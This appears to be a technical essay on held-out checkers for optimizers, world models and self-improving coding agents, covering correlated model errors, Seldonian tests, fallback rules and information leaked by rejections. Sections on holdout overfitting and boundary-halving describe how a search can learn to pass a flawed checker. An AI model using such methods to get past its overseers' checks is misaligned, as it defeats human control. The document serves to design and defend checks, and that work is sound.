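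Shared mistakes make a panel of models much less informative. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n voters with an average correlation of r carry as much information as n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones, which gives 2.2 for the nine models. With the same r, adding more models can't raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right in 99.99% of such cases.

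Other tasks show similar or higher correlations. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, the average correlation was 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations from 0.74 to 0.82. Earlier research on human forecasters found 0.1 to 0.3. The forecasting figures for the models probably overstate their shared flaws, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

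When two models both get a question wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that this happened 60% of the time on one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33% expected by chance. On questions about Colombian law, the figure was 87%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions.

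Models make the same mistakes partly because they share origins. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models and found that their average agreement on wrong answers was 42%. Having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even when they had different developers and architectures. As models improve, it may therefore become harder to find an accurate checker that makes different mistakes.

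Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Buying the checker from another company helps only a little. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate. The average was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families on a mix of tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. At error rates of 5%, lowering the correlation from 0.53 to 0.46 would reduce the share of exploits that pass from about 55% to 49%.

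A further problem with adding more checkers is that they can all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict. Chen ran 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%), while the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2.1%. The result rests on only those 17 problems, but it suggests that multiplying the error rates of several checkers would underestimate how often they all fail together.

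Most of these figures come from questions with known answers, and world models' errors about plans could be more correlated or less correlated than these. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of a robot's world model, does show the effect of sharing parts. The model makes five predictions using separate final layers on one shared network, and the spread of the predictions is meant to indicate how large the error might be. Replacing this with five separately trained networks improved the ratio of actual error to spread by a factor of 2.0 on four test runs and 1.8 on twenty others. Even separate training can't reveal an error that comes from an assumption built into all five networks.

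### Building a checker that fails differently

Training the two models on different data helps only if the data come from different sources. A new sample from the same source contains the same errors from a broken sensor, the same missing winter and the same mislabelled positions. Recordings from another site or instrument help more than a second random half of the same dataset.

A checker built on physical equations pairs well with a learned search model because there's no obvious reason for their errors to coincide. The checker's errors come from wrong constants and omitted effects, such as friction, while the learned model's errors cluster where training data were thin. This advantage disappears if the checker's simulator generated the search model's training data, or if engineers tuned the physics on the recordings that trained the search model.

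Using different teams protects less against shared mistakes than it might seem. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities. The teams had worked from the same specification and faced the same difficult geometry. Two independently written specifications would address part of this problem. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that used two and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote code.

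Hardware engineers look for failures that would hit every copy at once and change the designs to prevent them, rather than relying on separate designs to turn out different by luck. For a pair of world models, that means listing what both depend on (data, labels, simulator, pretrained network, assumptions about the weather) and building the checker to differ on the items most likely to be wrong.

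When the checker has to be a language model, a test that takes little compute can help in choosing one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the answers of 38 models to open-ended questions, separately and in pairs. If two models' texts compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. After correcting for the mix of characters in the texts, this measure predicted which pairs would fail together on ten unrelated tests, while similarity of meaning alone did not. The most different pairs had about half the excess shared failure of the most similar ones. But with capability and meaning held constant, the correlation between difference and shared failure was only about −0.22, so the test is useful for finding candidates but not for confirming that one is suitable.

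### Measuring what remains

The obvious approach is to look at how much the models disagree, and it can't work on its own. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the error of each model j into a shared part c and a private part uⱼ, all independent of one another. For the average score of J models with equally variable private errors,

Variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

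Expected disagreement = [(J − 1)/J] Var(u)

The second line does not include the shared error, so two models with a large shared error and small private errors will agree closely even though both are wrong.

The scores alone cannot show how much error the models share. If some plans were better than they seem and others worse, by amounts that average to zero, and every model's error on each plan changed by the same amount in the opposite direction, all the scores would stay the same. No analysis of the scores could therefore distinguish the two situations. Afrin and Shihab conclude that measuring shared error requires either outside evidence about true quality or extra assumptions.

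For a search model and a checker, the outside evidence comes from real tests of the plans the search selects. The fraction of bad plans that the checker passes gives its false acceptance rate on those plans without estimating r. If the checker's usual false acceptance rate is 5%, an independent checker should pass two or three of 50 bad plans, while a checker with r = 0.3 would pass about 17. So 50 bad plans are enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to establish that the rate is very low.

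A mistake in the answer key makes every accurate model look wrong on the same question, and random noise in a quality measure also looks like an error that all the models share. Such errors in the outside evidence probably inflate some of the correlations between language models. Afrin and Shihab's correction uses two measures of quality whose errors are unrelated, so that the noise cancels on average. Ideally the measures come from different mechanisms, such as an exact test and a separate judge. But the method needs a lot of data. In their trial on school mathematics problems, 80 pairs of answers gave a guarantee too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs.

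Such measurements can't practically confirm very low failure rates. If two models each fail on one plan in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one in a million, and confirming that rate would take about 3 million tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They found that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the reliability aircraft software needs, and that the arguments for assuming independence without experimental evidence are too weak.

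## Held-out checks that have been built and measured

Few working systems follow the whole protocol. Some keep the checker away from the search but use it hundreds of times, and others use the same models to search and to check.

| System | What is searched | What checks | What follows a failure | Is the checker kept from the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldonian algorithms | Prediction rules and treatment policies | A statistical test on data set aside | The existing rule stays in use | Yes, if the user tests once |
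| ME-TRPO | Policies for simulated robots | The learned models that trained the policy | Training stops and the robot collects new data | No |
| Humanoid-Gym | Walking policies for humanoid robots | A second physics simulator | The developer retrains | Yes, until the developer retrains |
| BindCraft | Protein designs | A second version of AlphaFold2, then a laboratory | The search starts on another design | Yes, but it judges every design |
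| Self-improving agents | Programs that check permissions | A suite of tests | Depends on the fallback rule | No, the editor sees the results |

### A test that can end with no solution

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed learning algorithms that return a solution only if it passes a safety test. They called them Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with any value above zero counting as unacceptable, and chooses a tolerated failure probability δ, such as 5%. The algorithm must then satisfy

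Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns. The probability is over datasets. If many users each ran the algorithm on fresh data, at most 5% of the runs would return an unacceptable solution.

The limit δ applies to the false acceptance rate, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the returned solutions are acceptable. If every candidate the search produced were bad, up to 5% of the runs could still return a solution, and all of them would be bad.

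UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial, explains the simplest version. The algorithm splits the data into candidate data and safety data. It searches the candidate data for one solution and measures that solution's undesirable behaviour on each of the m safety records. From the average μ and the standard deviation σ of those measurements, it computes

Upper bound = μ + tσ/√m

For δ = 5%, t is the 95th percentile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which is about 1.7 for moderately sized samples. The algorithm returns the solution if the upper bound is zero or less, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

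Suppose a candidate averages −0.1 on the safety data, well below the limit of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 safety records, the upper bound is −0.1 + 1.66 × 0.05, or −0.017, so the candidate passes. With 25 records and the same average, the bound is +0.071, so the candidate fails. "No Solution Found" can therefore mean either that the candidate is bad or that there were too few data to tell.

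Candidate selection uses the test's formula and the candidate data to predict which solutions will pass, and looks for the best of them. These predictions tend to be too optimistic when performance and safety conflict, probably because the search has overfitted the candidate data, so the tutorial doubles the margin tσ/√m when making them. The guarantee still holds however the algorithm finds the candidate, provided that it doesn't use the safety data to find it.

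The bound assumes that the average of the measurements follows a bell curve, which is roughly true for large samples. Bounds without that assumption need more data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compared three bounds on three tasks, including Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The bound with the fewest assumptions never allowed a change of policy with 50 recorded runs, but did with 900. A bound based on resampling the data allowed improvements with as few as 50. With all three bounds, the algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe in under 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, when 5% was allowed, and never on the other two tasks.

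There is no settled rule yet for how much data to set aside. The 2015 paper keeps 80% for the test. The sample code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* keeps 60%, which the page calls arbitrary. Cho, Evnine and Kallus (2025) point out that splitting the data works poorly when effects are small compared with noise and there are many candidate policies.

### What the safety test prevented

One of the 2019 experiments predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

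Another experiment used 200 trials on a detailed simulation of a patient with type 1 diabetes to adjust the formula for calculating insulin doses before meals. A standard algorithm often chose settings that caused more dangerously low blood sugar, even though its objective penalized that. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found an improvement with one to five months of data. By the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure put its failure rate below about 1.5%.

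The diabetes result is better evidence for the statistical bound than for a single held-out check, because the algorithm tested all the candidate settings and chose among those that passed. In the grade experiment, the algorithm selected one candidate and then tested it.

The new settings also often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar. The test did not check for this, because the user had only asked the algorithm to limit low blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues switched the constraint to high blood sugar, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. This was correct, because each of the 27 settings it could choose either broke the constraint or made the treatment worse by its main objective.

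### Why a second run needs a new guarantee

A user who gets "No Solution Found" will be tempted to run the algorithm again with another random seed. If the new candidate is tested on the same safety data, the original guarantee no longer covers the whole procedure. Each test has a probability of up to δ of passing a bad candidate, so the probability that at least one of k tests does so can be as high as kδ. At δ = 5%, this limit reaches 100% after 20 tests and no longer guarantees anything.

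Using fresh data for every test would keep the 5% limit valid for each test separately, but would not solve this on its own. If twenty bad candidates each have a 5% chance of passing an independent test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

Reusing the data creates a further problem if the user finds out which safety records the first candidate failed on and adjusts the search to do better on those. This breaks the tutorial's one condition, because the safety data have then helped to find the second candidate. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) describes the extreme case, in which the algorithm chooses from all the solutions that look safe on the full dataset. The error limit is then δ multiplied by the number of possible solutions.

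The designers of Daedalus, the 2015 paper's repeated procedure, knew about this and partly accepted it. Daedalus collects more data in each round and throws away the test data after accepting a policy. The designers recommended a variant that keeps the old test data, even though those data had influenced which policies came next. They expected the bias to be small and the larger test set to help considerably, and the low error rates above come from this variant. Accepting the bias is reasonable for an ordinary optimizer on a simple task, but it would be harder to defend for a powerful search that has many rounds to find the test's weak spots.

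The 2017 paper also gives an early fallback rule. If the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", the user goes back to the existing solution, called the baseline. This works well for the insulin formula because the constraint is that the new settings must be no worse than the old ones, so the baseline passes by definition. (An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would also meet the guarantee, so a safety record means little without a count of how often the algorithm returned anything.)

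### An ensemble that trains the policy and checks it

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) introduced ME-TRPO, which trains policies to control simulated bodies such as a swimmer, an ant and a humanoid. It trains several neural networks to predict how the body moves, and trains the policy on their predictions. At each predicted step, it picks one network at random to make the prediction, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one network's errors.

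The check runs after every five updates to the policy. Each network estimates whether the new policy is better than the old one, and training continues as long as more than 70% of them predict an improvement. With five networks, that means at least four. If the policy keeps failing the check for 25 updates, training stops. The policy then runs in the real environment for 3,000 steps (6,000 for the humanoid), the networks learn from the new data, and training resumes.

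ME-TRPO matched the best methods that learn without a model, with about a hundredth of the data. When the researchers replaced ME-TRPO's ensemble with a single network on the swimming task, predicted performance rose during training while real performance fell.

Kurutach and colleagues compared six ways of deciding when to stop training:

| Stopping method | What they reported |
|---|---|
| The ensemble's verdict | Good performance across tasks, with no extra setting to tune |
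| Performance in the real environment | Not the best: too cautious, and the models end up poorly trained |
| A fixed 50 updates, or a fixed 5 | Good performance if the number happens to suit the task |
| Average score in the training simulations, or the verdict of one model | Shown only as learning curves |

The real environment was not the best checker in ME-TRPO, even though no checker could be more accurate. This is because a rejection in ME-TRPO has a different purpose, which is to help correct the models. A policy that exploits a model's error fails in the real environment and produces the data needed to correct that error, but a perfect checker stops the policy before it can produce the data. Letting policies fail only makes sense where failure does little harm, and the result is not an argument against real tests for a plan that someone is about to rely on.

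The ensemble is not a held-out checker, because the same networks train and evaluate the policy. The networks also learned from the same data and differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. In the molecule-design experiment, a second model of this kind could reveal only the errors specific to one training run. The ensemble also evaluates the policy repeatedly, 20 times per 100 updates.

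The researchers make a similar argument against checking with a single model. They found that testing the policy from new starting positions was not enough, because the same model still did the evaluation and tended to make consistent mistakes. An ensemble reduces this problem, but only for mistakes on which its members differ. A held-out check could use a separate network, trained on recordings the others never saw and consulted only once, after training had finished.

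### Training in one simulator and testing in another

The "real" environment in those experiments was another simulator, MuJoCo, which robotics developers also use as a checker. Humanoid-Gym, which Gu, Wang and Chen released in 2024, trains humanoid robots to walk in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs large numbers of robots in parallel. The developer then runs the finished policy in MuJoCo, which calculates motion and contact differently. If the policy relies on a quirk of Isaac Gym, such as a foot that grips the floor slightly too well, the robot will probably stumble in MuJoCo. The developer can then find the flaw without risking a fall that could wreck a real robot.

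Gu and colleagues adjusted MuJoCo to match a real robot's movements, which gave the checker some independent evidence. They also ran policies on two real humanoids, 1.2 and 1.65 metres tall, without further training. These successes are encouraging, but they don't show how many bad policies from Isaac Gym would also pass in MuJoCo.

The two simulators can also share mistakes. Both need a description of the robot's masses and joints, and if the developer gives them the same wrong figures, they will be wrong in the same way. Wang and colleagues note in their robotics survey that contact, friction and material properties are hard to estimate from images, so a wrong guess about the floor could easily end up in both simulators.

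A developer who sees the policy stumble in MuJoCo will normally change the training and try again. After enough rounds, MuJoCo becomes part of the search, which leaves the real robot as the only check still independent of the search.

### Two versions of AlphaFold2 and a laboratory

BindCraft, which Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues published in 2025, designs proteins that bind to a chosen target protein. A binder might block a receptor on a cell or cover the part of an allergen that sets off a reaction. Its search model is AlphaFold2-Multimer, a version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 that predicts the joint structure of several proteins from their sequences.

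BindCraft starts with a random sequence and uses a network to predict how the resulting protein would be positioned against the target. It then adjusts the sequence using the network's gradients, which measure how each change would affect the prediction, until the network predicts binding with high confidence. Few ways of searching a model are more direct, and the same technique produces images that fool classifiers. A second network then rewrites the parts of the protein that don't touch the target.

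BindCraft checks each finished sequence with the original AlphaFold2, which DeepMind trained on single protein chains, and with physics-based scores. It discards designs that fail and generates new ones until enough have passed. A laboratory then makes the proteins that passed and measures whether they bind. Between 10% and 100% of the tested designs bound, depending on the target.

The two versions of AlphaFold2 are only partly independent. They come from the same company, have closely related architectures and were trained largely on the same public database of protein structures. The main difference is that the original version was never trained on complexes of several proteins, so it is unlikely to repeat an error that Multimer acquired from them, though it may well repeat errors about single proteins. Neither version was built to predict whether a cell can produce a protein or whether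 the protein will clump together, so a design can satisfy both and still be useless. The physics-based scores and laboratory tests are more independent of the search than the original AlphaFold2 is.

The filter tests many designs for each target, but this is less harmful than repeated testing usually is, because each attempt starts from a new random sequence and the rejection of one design doesn't affect the next. The false acceptance rate therefore stays about the same. On a hard target, where good designs are rare, most of the designs that pass could still be bad.

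Among designs that passed the same filter, success rates ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the target, which fits this explanation. Small samples probably account for part of the spread. If six out of six designs bind, the true success rate could still be as low as about 61%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

Success rates are lower in larger collections of results. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Overath and colleagues collected laboratory results for 3,766 designed binders against 15 targets, and only 11.6% had worked. Designers don't usually pay to make a protein that their own software has rejected, so most of these designs had presumably passed some filter.

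The best single predictor of success in the meta-analysis was a score calculated from AlphaFold3, the successor to AlphaFold2. Its average precision, which measures how well a score ranks working designs above failures, was about 1.4 times that of a widely used older score. This would be expected if a checker works better on designs that were not optimized against it, but AlphaFold3 is also a more accurate model, and the two scores use different formulas. This advantage may change as designers start to search with AlphaFold3 too.

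We can learn little from such data about the designs that filters reject, because hardly anyone makes them. A filter might reject half of all working binders without anybody noticing. Testing a few dozen randomly chosen rejected designs in the laboratory would give the false rejection rate and cost little compared with a large screening campaign.

### A rejection that changed nothing

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a rejection may fail to stop a bad plan that is already running.

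The study covers agents that improve their own code. A language model, the editor, repeatedly rewrites a small program that has to check permissions before acting, such as before writing a file or using a tool on someone's behalf. The editor's usual task is to make the program use fewer resources. One tempting way is to have the program save an earlier permission instead of asking again. In one recorded case, a user allowed a program to publish something and later withdrew consent, but the program kept publishing because the saved permission still looked valid.

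In each generation, the editor proposes two new versions. Both are tested alongside the current program on a suite of 24 scenarios, and the best version that passes runs next. The editor sees the test results, so this suite is not a held-out check. A separate hidden suite measures what the chosen programs do.

If all three versions fail, the current program stays in place under the "keep" rule, even though it has just failed the tests. Under a fallback rule, the system restores the founder, the original program, which is slow but correct.

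To compare the rules, the researchers collected 42 failed programs and gave both rules the same two proposals and test results for each. The tests rejected everything in 6 of the 42 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor, and in 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fallback rule restored safety in all of these cases, and the keep rule in none.

That outcome follows almost by definition, since keep runs a program known to be bad and the founder is known to be good. The more useful finding is that this situation arose in 14% of the cases with one strong editor and 19% with the other. All of these cases began with a failed program, so the figures don't show how often an agent ends up with one.

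A second comparison used 432 recorded sets of three programs, each consisting of a current program and two proposals. In 25 sets, no program passed the full suite. Keep left an unsafe program running in 14 of these and a program with some other fault in the other 11, while the founder was correct in all 25. Keep was safe in 96.8% of the 432 sets, but the tests had caught every one of the failures. The 14 unsafe cases come from only three histories, all with the editor Qwen3 Coder, so they are closer to three independent observations than to 14.

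In a longer follow-up, the researchers counted 346 cases of an unsafe program running after full testing had begun. In every case, the tests had rejected the current program and both proposals, and the system kept running the same code. All but one case involved Qwen3 Coder.

With better editors, the problem doesn't last as long, but it still occurs. The next table covers the 42 failed programs over six generations, which gives 252 choices of what to run. The first two rows combine results from three weaker editors, each of which worked on its own failures.

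| Editor | Rule when everything fails | Unsafe at the end, of 42 | Correct program running, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weaker editors | Keep | 14 | 140 |
| Three weaker editors | Restore the founder | 0 | 252 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Keep | 0 | 245 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Restore the founder | 0 | 252 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Keep | 1 | 239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Restore the founder | 0 | 252 |

GPT-5.6 Sol eventually repaired every program, so evaluating only the last generation would show no difference between the rules. But under the keep rule, a faulty program still ran in 7 of the 252 generations.

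After a rejection, the choice of which program to run is separate from the choice of which program to revise next. A system can run the founder while the editor revises a different program. When the three weaker editors revised the founder, still under "keep", only 1 of the 42 programs was unsafe at the end, compared with 14 when they revised the failed program.

### Choosing what runs next

Falling back to the last version that passed can fail when the rules change. Zhang and colleagues also tested this fallback, by changing the rules for permissions partway through. In 72 histories, a permission came to depend on something new, such as a grant held by someone further up the chain. They then took the most recent program in each history that had passed the full set of old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these 72 programs were unsafe, 15 had other faults, and 37 still worked. The founders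 all still worked because they look up the current permission every time.

Old verdicts can do even more damage when a system uses them to rank its programs. In another 48 histories, the system kept an archive of earlier versions with their original scores. After the rules changed, it still selected unsafe programs in 22 histories, through as many as 100 edits, although each of those archives contained a correct program. Updating the scores fixed all 22 on the original tests. On combinations of events the editors had never seen, 3 of the 48 programs were still unsafe after 60 edits with updated scores, compared with 25 with the original scores.

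The researchers made one change that broke every earlier program in the archive, including the founder, in 24 histories. The only safe choice left was to pause until a new version passed, which took one generation in 23 of the histories and two in the other.

The operator must therefore decide, before the check, what will run after any rejection. A complete instruction might read: "If the new plan fails, run last month's plan, provided it passes today's test. If it doesn't, stop." If the instruction is only to reject the new plan, the current plan keeps running by default, and it may be the reason someone was looking for a new one.

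In the main experiment, which had 288 histories, editing for efficiency cut running costs by 61% when testing was only partial at first, but only 193 histories ended with a fully correct program. With full testing from the start, all 288 ended with a correct program and running costs still fell by 43%. Going back to an earlier version that passed the current tests gave the same results. These savings exclude the cost of testing. If each new version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the better programs saved. At 100 batches per version, total costs were 35% to 37% below the founder's.

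The experiments started with a version known to be correct, which many operators don't have. The fallback rule in the 2017 paper on Seldonian algorithms also assumes an acceptable baseline, and Thomas and colleagues concede that their approach may not be viable where "No Solution Found" is not an allowed answer. Pausing a program that writes files is only annoying, but a person with diabetes still needs some dose of insulin, and a humanoid robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over. In such cases, stopping has to pass a test like any other plan.

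## What a rejection tells the searcher

Even a bare "no" tells the searcher something about the checker. How much it tells depends on how surprising the answer was.

### Bits per verdict

Information theorists measure surprise in bits. An answer that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. A rejection that the searcher thought 10% likely carries 3.3 bits, but one that it thought 99% likely carries only about 0.01, so the searcher learns almost nothing from it.

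A yes-or-no verdict gives the searcher at most 1 bit of information on average. If the chance of rejection is 10%, the average is 0.47 bits. A rejection gives more information than that because it is surprising, but most verdicts are the expected acceptances, which give less.

A few bits can matter a lot when they point to a flaw. Suppose a new plan sends a delivery robot across a lawn and otherwise matches last month's route, which passed. The searcher assigns a 1 in 11 chance that the checker treats wet grass differently from the search model. If it does, the plan has a 90% chance of being rejected, and if it doesn't, a 2% chance, which makes a rejection 10% likely overall. After a rejection, the chance that the checker treats wet grass differently rises to 9 in 11, or 82%. The searcher can then avoid the lawn or look for a way of crossing it that the checker accepts.

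The searcher also needs very little information to pick out a plan that the checker happens to overrate. Suppose there are again 1,000 worthless plans, and the searcher learns which one the checker overrates most. Identifying it takes only about 10 bits, but the checker's score for it is on average 3.2 standard deviations too high.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a general limit on this effect. If the errors in the scores are roughly bell-shaped with standard deviation σ, the average overrating of the chosen plan is at most

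σ√(2I)

where I is the information that the choice of plan contains about those errors, measured in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). Ten bits give a limit of 3.7 standard deviations, not far above the actual 3.2. A searcher that picks at random among the 100 most overrated plans uses only 3.3 bits, and its plan is still overrated by about 1.8 standard deviations.

The formula uses the average information in a verdict, which is 0.47 bits, and gives a limit of 0.8 standard deviations. The 3.3 bits from one surprising rejection can't be used because they aren't an average. Information about how good a plan really is doesn't count, because it doesn't inflate the score.

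### From a bare verdict to a written reason

A checker can return more than a verdict. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares how quickly a learner can find a hidden solution with different kinds of reply. The solution has L steps, each with S options, and is correct only if every step is right. The last column of the table applies the paper's results to ten steps with 20 options each. These numbers are rough because the results ignore constant factors.

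| What the reply contains | How the difficulty grows | Ten steps, 20 options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | S to the power L | 10 trillion |
| The number of the first wrong step | S × L | 200 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | L | 10 |
| The whole solution | Constant | 1 |

With only a verdict, the learner has to try whole combinations of steps. If the rejection also includes the location of the first mistake, the learner can solve the steps one at a time, in at most 20 tries each.

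Xu and colleagues welcome the drop from 10 trillion to 200 because they want machines to learn quickly, but it also shows how fast a searcher could learn what a held-out checker accepts, which is a problem for the checker's operator. The example understates the risk of bare verdicts because it has only one correct solution, while most checkers accept many plans, including some bad ones.

A plan checker can return a verdict, a score, the failed scenario or a written reason, reasonably ranked here from least to most revealing.

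A score in whole points from 0 to 100 carries up to 6.7 bits. It is more dangerous than an accept-or-reject verdict because it distinguishes between rejected plans. A searcher whose plan goes from 41 to 44 learns that its last change helped, which it could not learn from two rejections in a row.

The information revealed by scores also adds up. The ARC Prize is a competition in which programs solve visual puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the competition's organizers used the same 100 hidden tasks from 2020 to 2024 and disclosed about 10,000 scores on them. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) says each score revealed a "tiny but non-zero" amount of information, but many teams were adjusting their programs in response. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls this a slow leak that occurs even if nobody releases the test data.

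The leak doesn't always cause visible harm. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined the submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, and found little overfitting to the public scores.

The searcher can practise on a failed scenario. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of AI systems that work through code, treats an input that crashes a program as a different type of feedback from pass or fail. Counterexample-guided synthesis, which Jha and Seshia (2015) analyse in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, uses such inputs to write programs. A verifier examines each candidate program and returns a case on which it fails. The synthesizer adds the case to its examples and proposes another program, and the process repeats until the verifier finds no more failures.

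Jha and Seshia proved that returning only the smallest failed case, which an operator might do to leak less, does not change which programs the method can eventually find. It might still affect how long the search takes.

Counterexample-guided synthesis works because the verifier is right by assumption, so a program that satisfies it is correct. A held-out world model has errors, so a searcher that uses failed scenarios from it to revise its plan will end up with a plan that satisfies the model but may not work in reality.

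A written reason can reveal the most because it covers cases that the checker never ran. For example, "assumes that the wheels grip wet grass" applies to every route that crosses a lawn, while "fails in scenario 212" rules out only one route on one wet morning.

Experiments with AI agents give some idea of how much feedback helps. In *SWE-Test* (2026), agents look for an input that makes a program reach a chosen function and then take a chosen branch inside it. With feedback from a verifier, 75.2% of attempts reached the function, and 48.4% of those went on to succeed. Without feedback, the figures were 62.6% and 30.8%. Multiplying the two rates in each case gives an overall success rate of about 36% with feedback and 19% without.

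Part of any improvement after a rejection comes from trying again. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), coding agents revised the same first version of their work, given either a written list of its weaknesses or only the original request. On average, the revisions improved on the first version even without the list, and improved more with it.

Real systems often combine several of these forms. The programming judge in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) returns a single line with the verdict, the number of the failed test and a score out of 100. An operator who thinks of this as pass-or-fail testing overlooks that the test number and score also give the searcher information.

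The ranking isn't strict, since a score with ten decimal places can carry more bits than a short sentence. But the number of bits does limit how much the replies can raise the risk of a false conclusion. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that k bits of replies allow at most 2ᵏ different histories, so they can multiply that risk by at most 2ᵏ.

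### A thousand failures that add up to a pass

An example in Nakkiran and Błasiok's *The Generic Holdout* (2018) shows how scores on failed hypotheses can produce a false success. A scientist has measured d quantities, x₁ to x_d, and wants to know whether they predict an outcome y. They don't, because every number is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Each hypothesis is that y tends to rise with a particular weighted sum of the x's, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. The test multiplies y by the weighted sum in each of n held-out records and averages the products. The hypothesis passes if this average is above 1. The true average is 0 for every hypothesis.

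With 1,000 quantities and 100 held-out records, the example works like this:

1. The scientist tests each x on its own. The average products differ from 0 only by luck, typically by about 0.08 in one direction or the other, so all 1,000 hypotheses fail by a wide margin.
2. The holdout returns the average products, and the scientist notes which are positive and which are negative.
3. The scientist combines all the x's with equal weights of 1/√1,000, using a plus sign where the average product was positive and a minus sign where it was negative.
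4. Query 1,001 tests the combination. Every bit of luck now counts in its favour, so the average product is about 1,000 × 0.08/√1,000, or 2.5. The hypothesis passes easily.

The scientist has found nothing, because y is unrelated to all of the x's. In general, the final average is about 0.8√(d/n), so testing more weak hypotheses makes the false result look stronger. Testing each hypothesis on a different random part of the held-out data doesn't prevent this.

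In a plan search, each x might be a small change that makes no real difference, such as starting the robot's turn a moment earlier. The searcher scores 1,000 such changes one by one, keeps those that seem to help and reverses those that seem to hurt. Nakkiran and Błasiok say an honest but careless scientist could make the same mistake, and it looks a lot like ordinary good practice.

If the holdout returns only verdicts, step 2 fails because averages of +0.08 and −0.08 both produce a "no", so the scientist has no signs to combine. Guessing the signs gives another hypothesis whose average product is within a few tenths of 0, far below the pass mark. The 1,000 expected rejections carry practically no information, compared with the 1,000 bits in the signs of the scores.

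The protection depends on a high pass mark. If any average above 0 were enough to pass, each verdict would reveal the average's sign, and verdicts would protect no better than scores. But about half of the single hypotheses would then pass, so a scientist who had to stop at the first pass would usually stop after one or two queries. Nakkiran and Błasiok prove a theorem that limits the risk of a false discovery when the scientist sees only verdicts and must stop at the first pass.

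### Finding the boundary by halving

A searcher with one plan that passes and one that fails can use further verdicts to find the checker's limit more precisely. Suppose a robot's route passes at 1 metre per second and fails at 3. The searcher submits the same route at 2. If it passes, the limit is between 2 and 3, and if it fails, the limit is between 1 and 2. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it from 2 metres per second to about 2 millimetres per second.

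Halving is efficient because both answers are equally likely every time, so each verdict gives a full bit of information. The same method works for plans that differ in many ways, as long as the searcher can blend them, for example by moving every setting halfway from one plan to the other. Halving finds only one point on the boundary, but from there the searcher can try small changes in other directions and keep those that raise the search model's score without causing a rejection. Some attacks on image classifiers work in broadly this way, using only the classifier's final answers.

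Mapping the boundary takes many more queries when a plan has hundreds of settings. A real test whose results vary from run to run also gives unreliable answers near the boundary, so ten answers won't be enough. If the checker's limit is in the right place, finding it does little harm, because a plan that barely passes is still acceptable. The danger is that the searcher will follow the boundary to a place where the checker is wrong.

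A simple defence is to retire the checker as soon as it accepts a plan. Halving needs one plan that passes and one that fails, and under this rule the searcher never has both while it can still use the checker. It can collect any number of rejected plans, but two rejected plans don't show whether there is an acceptable one between them. However, the operator has to accept the first plan that passes, even if the searcher could have found a much better one with a few more tries.

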